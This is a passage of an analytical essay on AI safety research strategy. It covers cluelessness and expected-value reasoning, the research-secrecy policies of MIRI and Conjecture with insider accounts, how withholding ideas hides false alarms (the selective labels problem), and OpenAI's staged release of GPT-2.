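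Inaction may not count as merely allowing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen borrow an example in which an earthquake throws a man on top of someone who will suffocate unless he moves. If he lies still, it is hard to say that he merely let the other person die. Because of such cases, they are not completely confident that their argument favours staying still. A company that drops its safety research while building a powerful AI system is probably more like the man on top than like a bystander. So the extra weight given to harm supports inaction most clearly for people who have no other part in the danger.

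### When nobody can fill in the numbers

All of these calculations need estimates of B, H and p. The doubt in *Quotes* was whether anyone can make these estimates without choosing arbitrarily, a predicament philosophers call cluelessness.

Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes simple from complex cluelessness. A driver on the way to the supermarket faces the simple kind, with no reason to expect the trip's distant effects to be good rather than bad. Greaves thinks it is reasonable to treat good and bad effects as equally likely in such cases and decide on other grounds. Cluelessness is complex when there are specific reasons to expect good effects and specific reasons to expect bad ones, and they do not mirror each other. RLHF fits this description, because nothing suggests that its good and bad effects are the same size. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that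 the distinction fails, and that the problem is therefore worse than Greaves believes.

Anthony DiGiovanni has developed the most pessimistic version of the worry. In *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025), he raised the possibility that attempts to reduce extinction risk are neither positive, negative nor neutral when every consequence counts, including distant ones and the many that people are unaware of. He restated the argument in *Cluelessness* (2026) and asked for critiques, and the Effective Altruism Forum held an essay competition for them. According to one entry, *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, he thinks people are justified in preferring one action to another only if they in some sense expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would judge that action to have the higher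 expected value.

A range of probabilities shows what it would mean to fail this standard. Suppose H equals B, and the most anyone can honestly say about p is that it is between 10% and 70%. The expected value of acting is then between 0.8B and −0.4B. This differs from a tie, where an extra benefit of 0.05B would make acting better. Here the extra benefit only moves the range to between 0.85B and −0.35B, which still includes zero. The weak flag from the earlier example hardly helps, because it moves p to between 11% and 72%, which is still on both sides of the 50% threshold.

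A wide range of uncertainty does not always have this result. If p were between 10% and 30%, acting would be worth at least 0.4B, and the planner could go ahead without settling on a number. DiGiovanni therefore needs to show that, for nearly every action, the justified range includes values on both sides of the threshold once the effects nobody has thought of are counted. This is easy to believe of some actions but harder to believe of all of them, and a planner can at least look for actions where the known considerations point mostly the same way.

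Some people reject such ranges. One commenter on DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* cites the philosopher Adam Elga's article *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* and concludes that the argument is no cause for concern, because it relies on probabilities that are not sharp, meaning not single numbers. A pair of bets illustrates the case for sharp probabilities. The first pays $15 if an action reverses and costs $10 if it does not, and the second has the same stakes with the outcomes swapped. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. Somebody who puts the probability of reversal between 10% and 70% may see no reason to accept either bet alone, and so could turn down both. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one.

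The bets give a reason to avoid ranges, but they don't determine which single number to choose. If H equals B, someone who picks 49% should act and someone who picks 51% should not, and neither may be able to explain why the other is wrong. DiGiovanni's complaint that the choice is arbitrary still holds in such cases, but it is much weaker if every number that seems reasonable is well below the threshold.

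Another reply is that unknown good and bad effects should cancel out. The discussion of *Cluelessness* contains a good objection to this. Not knowing which side is larger does not mean that the two are equal, and learning of one new effect should change what people expect of the effects they are still unaware of. The assumed symmetry is therefore a weak basis for a decision, because each discovery breaks it.

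A more promising reply starts from DiGiovanni's own standard. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* points out that people may reach the idealised verdict indirectly, so in principle a planner could rely on how similar actions have turned out instead of listing every consequence. DiGiovanni could fairly answer that nobody has seen the distant effects of those past actions either. The reply works better for a limited goal, such as reducing the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 20 years, than for the good of everyone who will ever live. Most AI safety plans can be judged against the limited goal, though people who care about the distant future will want to know more.

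If none of these replies works, the planner is left without a preference, which does not favour inaction. The uncertainty is about the difference between acting and not acting, so nobody can say which is better. Inaction has a value of zero in the calculation only because it is the baseline, and its consequences are just as uncertain as those of acting.

Cautious rules for choosing without probabilities are not a reliable substitute for them. Suppose there are two possible worlds, each with invented risks of catastrophe.

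| | AI is very dangerous | AI is fairly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 33% | 1% |
| Do not act | 30% | 5% |

A planner who wants the least bad worst case should not act, because the worst-case risk is 30% without the work and 33% with it. A planner who wants to minimise the largest possible regret should act, because acting can be at most 3 percentage points worse than the alternative, while not acting can be 4 points worse. If the work lowered the risk in the dangerous world from 30% to 27%, both rules would favour acting. Steel mentions that people have proposed both rules as readings of the precautionary principle and that the two can conflict.

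Cluelessness justifies inaction only with a further premise, such as giving extra weight to doing harm, and even that may not be enough. If p is between 10% and 70%, B equals H and harms count double, the value of acting ranges from 0.7B to −1.1B, which still includes zero. A planner may still have other reasons to choose, such as a promise to colleagues or a benefit to people alive now, and DiGiovanni himself has proposed a way to resolve the problem in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025). But the planner cannot consistently say that the effects are too uncertain to support the work and then treat the same uncertainty as a reason to abandon it.

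## Secrecy-first research at MIRI and Conjecture

Researchers who cannot tell whether a result would help or harm can still do the work and delay publishing it. MIRI made this its general policy in November 2018. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought it useful for an AI research organisation to take this step, "if only so that it generates data" about the consequences, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*.

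### The 2018 policy

In 2017 MIRI began a research programme to find new foundations for AI. Gradient descent, the method used to train today's neural networks, builds a system through a huge number of small automatic corrections, and the result is hard to understand. MIRI wanted methods that people could understand and align from the start. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, called the aim "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense (Soares, 2018). He announced that most results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay inside MIRI unless somebody decided to release them, usually for a specific expected safety benefit.

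He gave five reasons:

- MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe.
- Half-finished ideas are of little use to other people. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electromagnetism, but most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.
- Researchers make faster progress if they do not have to write explanations or justify their intuitions to a wide audience.
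- Insights about alignment might lead to insights about capabilities, and researchers think more freely when they do not have to worry about this.
- Even when such a worry turned out to be silly, it was better to deal with it before publishing than before telling a colleague.

Only the last two reasons concern dangerous information. The others could justify a quiet period in any field, and Soares compared the policy to the way start-ups work in "stealth mode".

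Soares explained the danger with two analogies. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, guards against rounding errors but does not make computers faster. If MIRI's insights were like that, he thought it should spread them as widely as possible. His example of a more dangerous insight was probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. He thought it very difficult to tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI would have. He accepted that the danger would be smaller if existing methods were about to produce human-level AI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence anyone. But people at MIRI disagreed about the timing, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if human-level AI was that close.

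Soares concluded that many insights near alignment are "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless". Researchers at MIRI needed a reason to release a result, whereas most computer scientists need a reason to withhold one. Harmlessness is nearly impossible to prove because, as Soares wrote, it is very hard to know what ideas may follow five or ten years after an insight. Taken literally, the rule flags almost every result in the field as potentially relevant to capabilities.

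A delay costs less than a permanent veto, though. With B, H and p as before and publication as the action, let d be the share of the benefit that is lost by waiting. If waiting reveals for certain whether the result is dangerous, it beats immediate publication when

p > dB / (dB + H).

Suppose H is twice B. A permanent veto is better than publication only if p is above 33%. Waiting is better than publication if p is above 13% when delay loses 30% of the benefit, and above about 2% when it loses 5%. Soares's claim that early ideas are of little use to others therefore matters a great deal, because d is small if the claim is true. The calculation assumes that waiting settles the question. If waiting reveals nothing, MIRI loses part of the benefit and faces the same decision later.

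### Closed rooms

Soares's best argument is about how researchers think. MIRI's researchers knew that an insight about alignment could unpredictably help somebody build a more capable system. Many of them flinched from ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through, and they usually hadn't because it takes a lot of effort. Soares had noticed this in himself. He thought they were avoiding a wide range of ideas, which might include most of the deep ones they were looking for. Researchers who look only for ideas they can share with everybody must rule out any that are "only probably safe".

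MIRI therefore tried closed retreats and rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside except perhaps after a long and irritating approval process. Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there. Secrecy let them have an idea before judging its safety. If Soares is right, critics of the policy cannot compare secret research with the same research done in public, because researchers working in public would have fewer ideas.

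The evidence is researchers' own accounts of their thinking, and MIRI did not compare the results of closed and open work. MIRI (2020) later observed that small research retreats presumably get much of their energy from being new and short, though it suspected this was not the whole explanation. A permanent policy would not have either advantage.

The warning sign about capability spillover also causes the inhibition. People who regard nearly every insight as a possible danger will hesitate to look for new ones. Private discussion relieves the hesitation without testing whether the fear is justified, and a narrower idea of what is dangerous might relieve it too. MIRI could also have kept its early discussions private and still published by default after a review. Soares might answer that people relax only if they firmly expect their ideas to stay private, and that a review that usually ends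 in publication would undermine that expectation.

### Admitted costs and exceptions

Soares acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to attract and evaluate new researchers and to raise money. MIRI would also get less scientific feedback from outsiders, do less to speed up other people's work and bear the practical burden of keeping secrets. He called the loss of collaboration with outside researchers on the same problems "a real cost and not worth dismissing". These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it saw itself as less suited to outreach than before and was less constrained by funding.

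Secrecy did not quickly cause funding problems for MIRI. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others, and decided it did not need a formal fundraiser. Large funders may be more willing than the general public to trust an organisation whose work they cannot see. One commenter later told MIRI that withholding most of its work seemed a poor strategy for raising substantial money from the public.

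MIRI also made exceptions to its secrecy policy. Evan Hubinger, who joined after an internship at OpenAI, wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that MIRI had agreed to let his research agenda remain public by default. He thought collaboration with other safety researchers and the wider machine learning community was important. He would check results for possible harm and try to publish anything he did not believe posed a meaningful risk.

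A reply to Hubinger's post argued that the policy was meant to help researchers, not annoy them. It said that if everyone on a research programme thought the work should obviously be public, it should be made public without bureaucracy. But the reply also predicted that many people would call their work obviously safe without enough evidence, because machine learning researchers are rewarded for publishing. This is a reasonable defence of some pressure towards secrecy, but the policy it describes is much milder than requiring proof of harmlessness.

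By the end of 2020, MIRI's public work included two new mathematical frameworks. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, concerns reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered. MIRI kept most of its other work private and warned that the public part was unrepresentative.

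### The private programme fails

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on the programme it had begun in 2017, but disappointing concrete results. A year later it stopped making the programme its main focus. In MIRI's update, Soares wrote that the non-public project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to continue. He was unsure whether the cause was MIRI's implementation, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory, and he did not mention secrecy as a possible cause.

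Secrecy could still have contributed to the failure through one of the other causes. For example, an outside mathematician might have found the flaw in the theory, or an outside engineer might have improved the implementation. But a project this speculative could easily have failed in the open too. Soares predicted in 2018 that the policy would significantly speed up research, but by 2020 he thought the work was moving too slowly. This is only weak evidence against his prediction, since open research might have been even slower.

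MIRI abandoned its 2017 programme without much help from outsiders. During the pandemic, many of its researchers lived and worked together in rural areas. MIRI said this led to shorter feedback cycles, more experiments on the most important questions and more changes of direction, the largest of which was the move away from the programme. Feedback inside a closed group can therefore stop a failing project, though in this case it took about three years.

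Duncan Sabien of MIRI judged in late 2025 that a big research push had been "absolutely the right bet", although it produced essentially nothing. He dated the push to 2020 and 2021, so he may not have meant exactly the work discussed here. He was judging the decision to try a long shot, and someone could agree with him and still think MIRI should have tried it in public.

MIRI's priorities have since changed almost completely. In 2018 Soares said that MIRI was not trying to persuade anyone or build up the field. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that broad public communication and policy change were its top priority. MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. At the end of that year MIRI (2024) had several new teams and just over two years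 of financial reserves. As 2026 approached, a member of staff said in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that the new projects would differ from anything MIRI had tried before, so donors could not learn much about them from its history.

MIRI's new strategy is compatible with keeping research private. For example, reporters often ask why people can't just unplug a dangerous AI, and MIRI can answer without revealing unpublished results. MIRI attributes the change to the prospects of alignment research and government action, so it is not admitting that secrecy was a mistake.

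### Accounts from inside

307th quoted as evidence of paralysis Thomas Kwa's remark that MIRI was "overly cautious with infosec" (information security). Kwa made the remark in a published conversation, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). He worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, in a small team that Soares mentored. His account concerns a different project from the 2017 programme, which had already failed.

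The team could share its own ideas freely but needed permission to share Soares's. The two were hard to separate, because the point of the project was to learn Soares's way of thinking. Before sharing anything, the team would have needed a long conversation about which insights had come from which others. Kwa said this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all.

The rule existed because Soares and Yudkowsky supposedly had a mindset that was good for both alignment and capabilities. The fear was that if the team discussed its work with other alignment researchers, the mindset would spread among them, reach OpenAI and speed up its progress. Kwa thought there was too little evidence for this. His own experience gives another reason to doubt it, because the team had great difficulty understanding Soares even with whole weeks of meetings that ran for about four hours a day. A mindset that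 hard to teach seems unlikely to reach another company through casual conversation.

Kwa also described a specific harm. When the team finally discussed its work with Buck Shlegeris, a researcher outside the project, Shlegeris identified so many problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. Soares also withheld most of his technical ideas from the team because they were close to capabilities. Kwa thought access to them would probably have helped, but he was not sure.

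Kwa's teammates did not all agree with him. Jeremy Gillen found the security requirements "basically reasonable" and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, although the project failed to solve any part of alignment. Peter Barnett's view of the project was between Kwa's and Gillen's. Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and the long gaps between meetings. Secrecy was one of several things that delayed feedback, and it is unclear from the conversation how much it mattered.

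Kwa suggested the opposite default of working in public until the results became impressive and then going private. He reasoned that a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once. Outsiders who have read the early work could still complete the breakthrough themselves, but under his rule secrecy at least depends on evidence about the particular project. Kwa argued that a stuck team has little dangerous information to protect and more to gain from advice.

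Secrecy inside MIRI began before the 2018 announcement. Jessica Taylor (2021), in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, described her time as a researcher there from 2015 to 2017. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran workshops and worked closely with MIRI.) She wrote that researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. She also wrote that people discouraged her from publishing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, because serious discussion of the question could make AI arrive sooner. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge how dangerous they were.

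Commenters disagreed about the internal rule. One called it "nuts", arguing that people who understand the danger should be able to talk to each other and get as much done as possible. Others replied that armies, intelligence agencies and ordinary companies all restrict information to those who need it, because even trustworthy people make mistakes. Another defence was that an organisation should have such rules before it has a dangerous secret, because introducing them afterwards may be too late. The best objection was only to the ban on asking, which concealed little more than who had a secret project. Researchers could have admitted to having one without describing it.

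If Jessica Taylor's account is accurate, the rule worked against the purpose of working in private, because colleagues cannot think freely together if they may not ask about each other's work. But she left before the 2018 policy, which Soares presented as a way to let researchers share ideas internally before judging how dangerous they were. That policy may have corrected the problem she described, though Kwa's account suggests that some of it remained, or came back, in how Soares dealt with the team.

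Outsiders can't easily judge whether MIRI was too cautious. In his reply to *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, Steven Byrnes pointed out that some people at MIRI presumably disagreed with Kwa, or MIRI would not have had the policy. He said he couldn't tell who was right without knowing the secrets. 307th had assumed that the unpublished work was alignment research, but Byrnes doubted that this was obvious, since ideas can bear on alignment without being attempts to solve it.

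### Conjecture's three levels

In 2022, Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, published a much more detailed policy on information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm. The policy covered only hazards that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. Each project was classed as secret, private or public. Staff could discuss secret projects only with people on a written list, private projects only with named groups, such as Conjecture and another safety organisation, and public projects with anyone.

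Like MIRI, Conjecture favoured secrecy when in doubt. Any new technical or conceptual project that "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress" had to start as secret. Anyone could ask for secrecy, and Connor Leahy, who led the company, had to justify a refusal. Lifting secrecy was much harder. A secret project could become private only if all its members and the company's information-hazard coordinator agreed. It could then become public only if all its members agreed again, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders. If a project has five members and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, all five will agree only 33% of the time. So a project made secret by a false alarm could stay secret for a long time.

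Conjecture kept secrets from its own staff because a leak becomes more likely as more people know a secret. If 30 people each have a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 74%, and it falls to 4% if each has a 90% chance. The calculation assumes that everyone knows everything and that leaks are independent, but it shows why a company might limit access even among people it trusts.

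The policy was also more flexible than MIRI's general rule. Staff could discuss an idea openly if it was unlikely to improve capabilities and would help alignment, and the whole company was to review the policy every quarter. The document also contradicts Soares on the value of early ideas, estimating that 99% of ideas are "brain food", whose entire value comes from being shared. If this is right, waiting loses a large share of the benefit, and the case for delay is much weaker than Soares thought.

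Conjecture does not seem to have published the results of its reviews. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the policy prevented a harmful leak, delayed useful work or was dropped.

### The six warning signs applied to secrecy

Secrecy looks best when judged by irreversibility, because MIRI can release a withheld result next year but cannot take back one it has published. But MIRI cannot recover the time lost by waiting, and a researcher who would have built on the result may have moved to another field.

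The warning sign about controlling an organisation later clearly applies. Soares expected MIRI's future leaders to make better decisions about what to release. That plan works only if those leaders still have good judgement and people who leave keep the secrets. Some staff on the private programme left in 2020. Conjecture took the problem seriously enough to name three people who would succeed Leahy, in order, as keeper of its secrets.

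Secret research also depends on funders willing to pay for work they may never see. Open Philanthropy provided over two-thirds of MIRI's 2020 contributions. Few other funders could have replaced that much money, though this does not show that Open Philanthropy influenced the research or that MIRI would have had more donors if it had published.

Secrecy can also create a false sense of security. People who know that MIRI has a secret programme may assume it is going well and work on something else. Between 2018 and 2020, they could not see how little it was producing. MIRI reduced this risk by saying openly in 2019 that it was disappointed with the programme and in 2020 that it had failed.

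The other two signs apply less directly. Secrecy keeps ideas away from people who would misuse them, but other organisations can co-opt the practice by citing safety when they withhold results for commercial reasons. Secrecy also limits capability spillover unless a secret leaks. If closed research works as well as Soares believed, it will produce more insights worth stealing.

A planner who reads the six signs loosely can therefore find all of them in secrecy. A stricter reading leaves three: later control, dependence on funders and false security. Publication raises the other three, since it can spread capabilities, it can give ideas to people with other aims, and it can't be undone. Under either reading, a veto on every flagged action rules out both secrecy and publication, so it fails Steel's consistency test. MIRI avoided this contradiction by checking mainly for capability spillover,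 and by checking only publication for it.

### No MIRI that published

The data Clark hoped for consists of one programme that ran in private and failed. Measuring how secrecy affected it would require knowing how the same people would have done with the same ideas if they had published from 2018 onwards.

MIRI's public research is the closest comparison for its secret research. Sabien considers the public Agent Foundations work a clear success because many of its ideas have become basic to discussions of agency. But that work began earlier and addressed different problems, and MIRI chose what to make public. Any difference in results could come from the subjects or the people rather than secrecy. Other safety groups published much more than MIRI did, but they pursued different approaches, and in 2020 MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about most of those too.

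It is even harder to assess whether the policy prevented harm, which was its main purpose. If the private results would have been useless to AI developers, MIRI gave up feedback and collaboration for no gain in safety, and the policy was a false alarm. If one of the results would have made training much more efficient, withholding it may have been worth all those losses. The programme's failure makes the first possibility more likely, but a theory that doesn't lead to alignment can still contain an idea that speeds up AI.

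## How withholding work hides false alarms

People outside MIRI can't tell whether its private results were dangerous, because they haven't seen them. The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever a warning sign persuades a researcher to withhold an idea. Suppose she thinks of a new way to train models and worries that it would speed up AI development, so she tells only a few trusted colleagues. Nobody outside the group tests it, finds a mistake in it or points out that somebody published it five years ago. She goes on believing the idea is dangerous, which gives her a reason to withhold the next similar one.

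Her mistakes in the other direction are easier to notice. If she publishes something she thought was safe and a company uses it to build a stronger model, other people may well tell her she was wrong, and she will probably be more careful next time. Since she hears about her misses but never about her false alarms, she will tend to see more and more work as dangerous.

### Outcomes exist only for released ideas

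This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome, or "label", of a case. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail. If a judge releases a defendant, the court finds out whether the defendant comes back for the hearing. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody finds out what would have happened, so jailing many people who would have come back doesn't make the judge's record look worse. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new way of making decisions come from the same system that people want to improve.

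Suppose a research group has 100 ideas, and an idea counts as harmful if publishing it would increase the risk from AI. A warning sign flags 80 of the ideas, and the group withholds all 80. It publishes the other 20, and one of those is harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and withheld | ? | ? | 80 |
| Not flagged, published | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Total | ? | ? | 100 |

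The top row, for the 80 withheld ideas, has no outcomes, and the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and precision all depend on how many of those ideas are harmful. If x of them are harmful, the hit rate is x/(x + 1), the false-alarm rate is (80 − x)/(99 − x) and precision is x/80. Even the bottom row, for published ideas, depends on someone's estimate of what would have happened without publication.

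| Harmful ideas among the 80 withheld | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 81% | 0% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| 40 | 98% | 68% | 50% |
| 80 | 99% | 0% | 100% |

Every row of this table fits what the group has observed. If four of the withheld ideas are harmful, the warning sign is useless, because the rate of harm is 5% among both flagged and unflagged ideas. The group could still truthfully report that only one of its 20 published ideas had a bad result, and it would probably credit its own caution.

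Researchers who study courts can partly get around this problem because some judges are stricter than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, a strict one releases 80, and both see similar people. To test a computer model that predicts who will miss a hearing, a researcher takes the 90 defendants the lenient judge released and removes the 10 with the highest predicted risk. The remaining 80 were all released, so the researcher knows their outcomes and can compare them with those of the strict judge's 80. *The Selective Labels Problem* calls this method contraction. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) also relies on differences between decision-makers, and requires that cases be assigned to them more or less at random.

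AI safety has lenient and strict decision-makers too, and a university may publish the kind of idea that MIRI would withhold. But ideas aren't assigned to them at random. MIRI's researchers were looking for an alternative to today's neural networks, so their ideas differed from a typical university's. And if everyone in the field agrees that some kind of idea is dangerous, no decision-maker will be lenient about it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests using the experts' agreement to fill in missing outcomes, on the assumption that experts who consistently agree are probably right. That may be reasonable for experienced doctors, but in AI safety it would assume the answer, since the question is whether researchers are right when they agree that an idea is dangerous.

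*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out conditions under which measures such as the hit rate can be calculated exactly. Among cases with the same recorded features, the decision to release must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of release. Withholding every flagged idea breaks the second condition, because flagged ideas have no chance of release. The hit rate can then be narrowed only to a range, which in the example is 0% to 99%.

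Releasing a few flagged ideas at random would slowly narrow the range. If 20 of the 80 were harmful, ten chosen at random would all be harmless a little less than 5% of the time. So ten harmless releases would be fairly good evidence that under a quarter of the flagged ideas are harmful. But anyone who takes the danger seriously will hesitate to run this experiment, and they would be right to hesitate if the potential harm were large enough.

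The group can detect some false alarms without releasing the work. It can search the literature to see whether an idea is already known, test it privately to see whether it works, or show it to one outsider who promises to keep it secret. These checks don't settle whether a new idea that works would be harmful, but they would rule out ideas that are wrong or already known.

### Why false alarms cost the claimant little

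A machine learning researcher who had worked at Conjecture argued in 2023 that people in AI safety often skip these checks. He had many times heard of an idea that was supposedly too dangerous to share, and later found it had been in the machine learning literature for several years, with mixed results. Skipping the literature search can seem rational, he wrote, because someone who has decided not to pursue an idea gains little from hours of reading about it. A gap in the literature is also weaker evidence of novelty than it looks, because researchers rarely publish failures. Several doctoral students may have tried the idea and given up.

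He thought social rewards made this worse. People who claim to have a dangerous idea seem clever and responsible, and no one can check the claim. An experiment to test it would look like capabilities work, which others in the field may frown on. So people may benefit from overclaiming, with almost no risk of a penalty. He also worried that leaders could defend a bad decision by citing reasons too dangerous to reveal.

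He argued from personal observation against overusing secrecy, and he allowed for exceptions. He did not count how many claims of danger he had heard or how many had turned out to be false. His sample also has a selective labels problem, because he could judge only the ideas that people eventually told him, and they may have guarded the most dangerous ones more closely. The argument about rewards doesn't depend on his sample, but it leaves out some disadvantages of secrecy. Soares expected secrecy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit and raise money, and a young researcher who publishes nothing has little to show an employer.

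The critic doubted that a small group of trusted reviewers would solve the problem, because the reviewers would soon be overloaded and because most advances in a field come from people nobody would have picked at the start. If machine learning researchers had shared their findings only with existing experts in 2012, most of those who have since contributed would never have entered the field. Others disputed this picture of science. One pointed to Claude Shannon, who worked out most of information theory nearly alone, and argued that a few compact ideas can matter more than everything built on them. The disagreement matters for secrecy because closed groups lose most of the contributions if alignment needs many small ones, whereas if it depends on one or two deep ideas, they lose less and a leak could do more damage.

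People who work on preventing catastrophic pandemics have made a similar complaint about their field. Senior biosecurity experts disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss, and newcomers can't easily learn where the limits are because explaining them might reveal the dangerous information. So newcomers tend to defer to a short list of approved projects, such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light. Some of these are expensive. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion at $500 each and last around five years. To justify that spending, advocates have to describe the kind of pandemic that would require respirators, which they are reluctant to do in public.

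A grantmaker in the field replied that information hazards were only one cause of the silence. She said her own organisation could be more open just by overcoming ordinary obstacles, such as the time needed to write things up and worries about donor relationships. Biosecurity also has better evidence than AI safety that discussing threats can cause harm. Al-Qaeda reportedly began exploring biological weapons after learning that the United States was worried about them.

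### The case for waiting

Steven Byrnes stays silent about ideas that others will have to discover anyway, so he loses little by waiting if an idea is true. If it is false, his silence has spared everyone a distraction. Meanwhile, he can work on one of alignment's many other problems.

This is a good argument for an individual with other things to do, but a weaker reason for secrecy in general. If someone else will publish the idea in two years, publishing it now gives both AI developers and safety researchers a head start of at most two years. The prospect of rediscovery therefore reduces both the harm and the benefit of publishing, but doesn't show which is larger. Staying silent, as Byrnes does, is best suited to ideas that safety researchers don't need soon.

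Rediscovery sometimes shows that a withheld idea was sound. America's National Security Agency probably knew about differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking codes, years before academics published it and showed that it worked. But false ideas seldom get published, so rediscovery mostly confirms the true ones. If Byrnes withheld ten ideas and other people later published three, he would learn that those three were sound but learn nothing about the other seven. He might reasonably feel vindicated, even though those seven could all have been worthless.

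A published idea can also seem harmless for reasons that have little to do with the idea. Byrnes thinks a correct guess by an unknown person is probably not dangerous, because people make such guesses constantly and nobody listens. If a famous scientist presented the same guess at a major conference, it might set off a rush of work. He also worries about theoretical neuroscience, where one discovery may do nothing impressive until the others have been made. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* extends this point to research in general, describing science as a tree of technologies that unlock one another. It argues that whether a result helps or harms depends on its context. A result that was harmless in 2019 could therefore be harmful now.

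People who think nearly every AI idea is dangerous to spread also argue that alignment takes more sequential work than capabilities, meaning that more of its steps have to wait for earlier ones to finish. Extra people can't speed up such work much, so they think the best way to help is to avoid speeding up capabilities. Secrecy would make alignment harder, but they think that is better than the current situation, in which researchers casually post results that any company can use.

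Secrecy may not help even if alignment does need more sequential time. Suppose, with invented figures, that under open publication alignment would take 20 years and dangerous AI 15, so alignment would arrive five years late. If safety researchers stop publishing, dangerous AI might take 16 years, but alignment would slow down too, because people would have to repeat steps that others had already finished in private. If alignment then took 24 years, it would arrive eight years late, which is worse than under open publication. If it took only 20½, secrecy would have gained half a year. The argument therefore depends on whether the withheld results matter more to capabilities or to alignment. A long chain of steps may even be a reason to share, since researchers don't have to repeat steps that others have published.

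Anyone who accepts the broad view will also have trouble finding out whether it is wrong. People who follow it publish almost nothing about AI, so they will rarely see one of their ideas turn out to be harmless. By the same argument, researchers should keep their ideas entirely to themselves for now, because no private system for sharing them exists, and this rules out easier checks too.

### GPT-2

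OpenAI once released a model it had flagged as dangerous and watched what happened. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, but held back the full version because it worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. It released a version with 124 million parameters that month, then 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. This let OpenAI see what people did with each weaker model before it released a stronger one.

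*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) divides potential misusers into three tiers, from lowest to highest: people with few skills or resources, people who can program well enough to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups, including those backed by states. OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate movements. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, apparently because of the press coverage, but the talk had declined by mid-May. A few had explicit plans but didn't seem to have the skills to carry them out, and nobody was sharing clearly malicious code.

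Outside researchers also got access to GPT-2. In a Cornell University study, people rated the credibility of its text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the full model. The small size of the last increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full version. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extra training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

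When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-2's successor GPT-3, reported that OpenAI had still found no successful misuse by groups in the two lower tiers, and that professional threat analysts had seen no discernible change in the operations of the top tier.

OpenAI's monitoring could not rule out misuse. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that states and sophisticated criminals are hard to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with language models. OpenAI mostly watched for people discussing misuse in public. Searching for generated text would have been difficult because OpenAI's best detector caught only about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's output. If 1% of the posts on a forum came from GPT-2 and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human posts,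 about five in six flagged posts would be human. OpenAI estimated that a practical detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

The original warning may have been a false alarm, or the delay may have prevented some misuse by giving people time to prepare, in which case the good outcome is partly due to the warning. The delay may also have made no difference, because other people were building the same thing. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, who later led Conjecture, replicated the model as a student. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, says he planned to publish his version in defiance of OpenAI but changed his mind after talking with OpenAI and other researchers.

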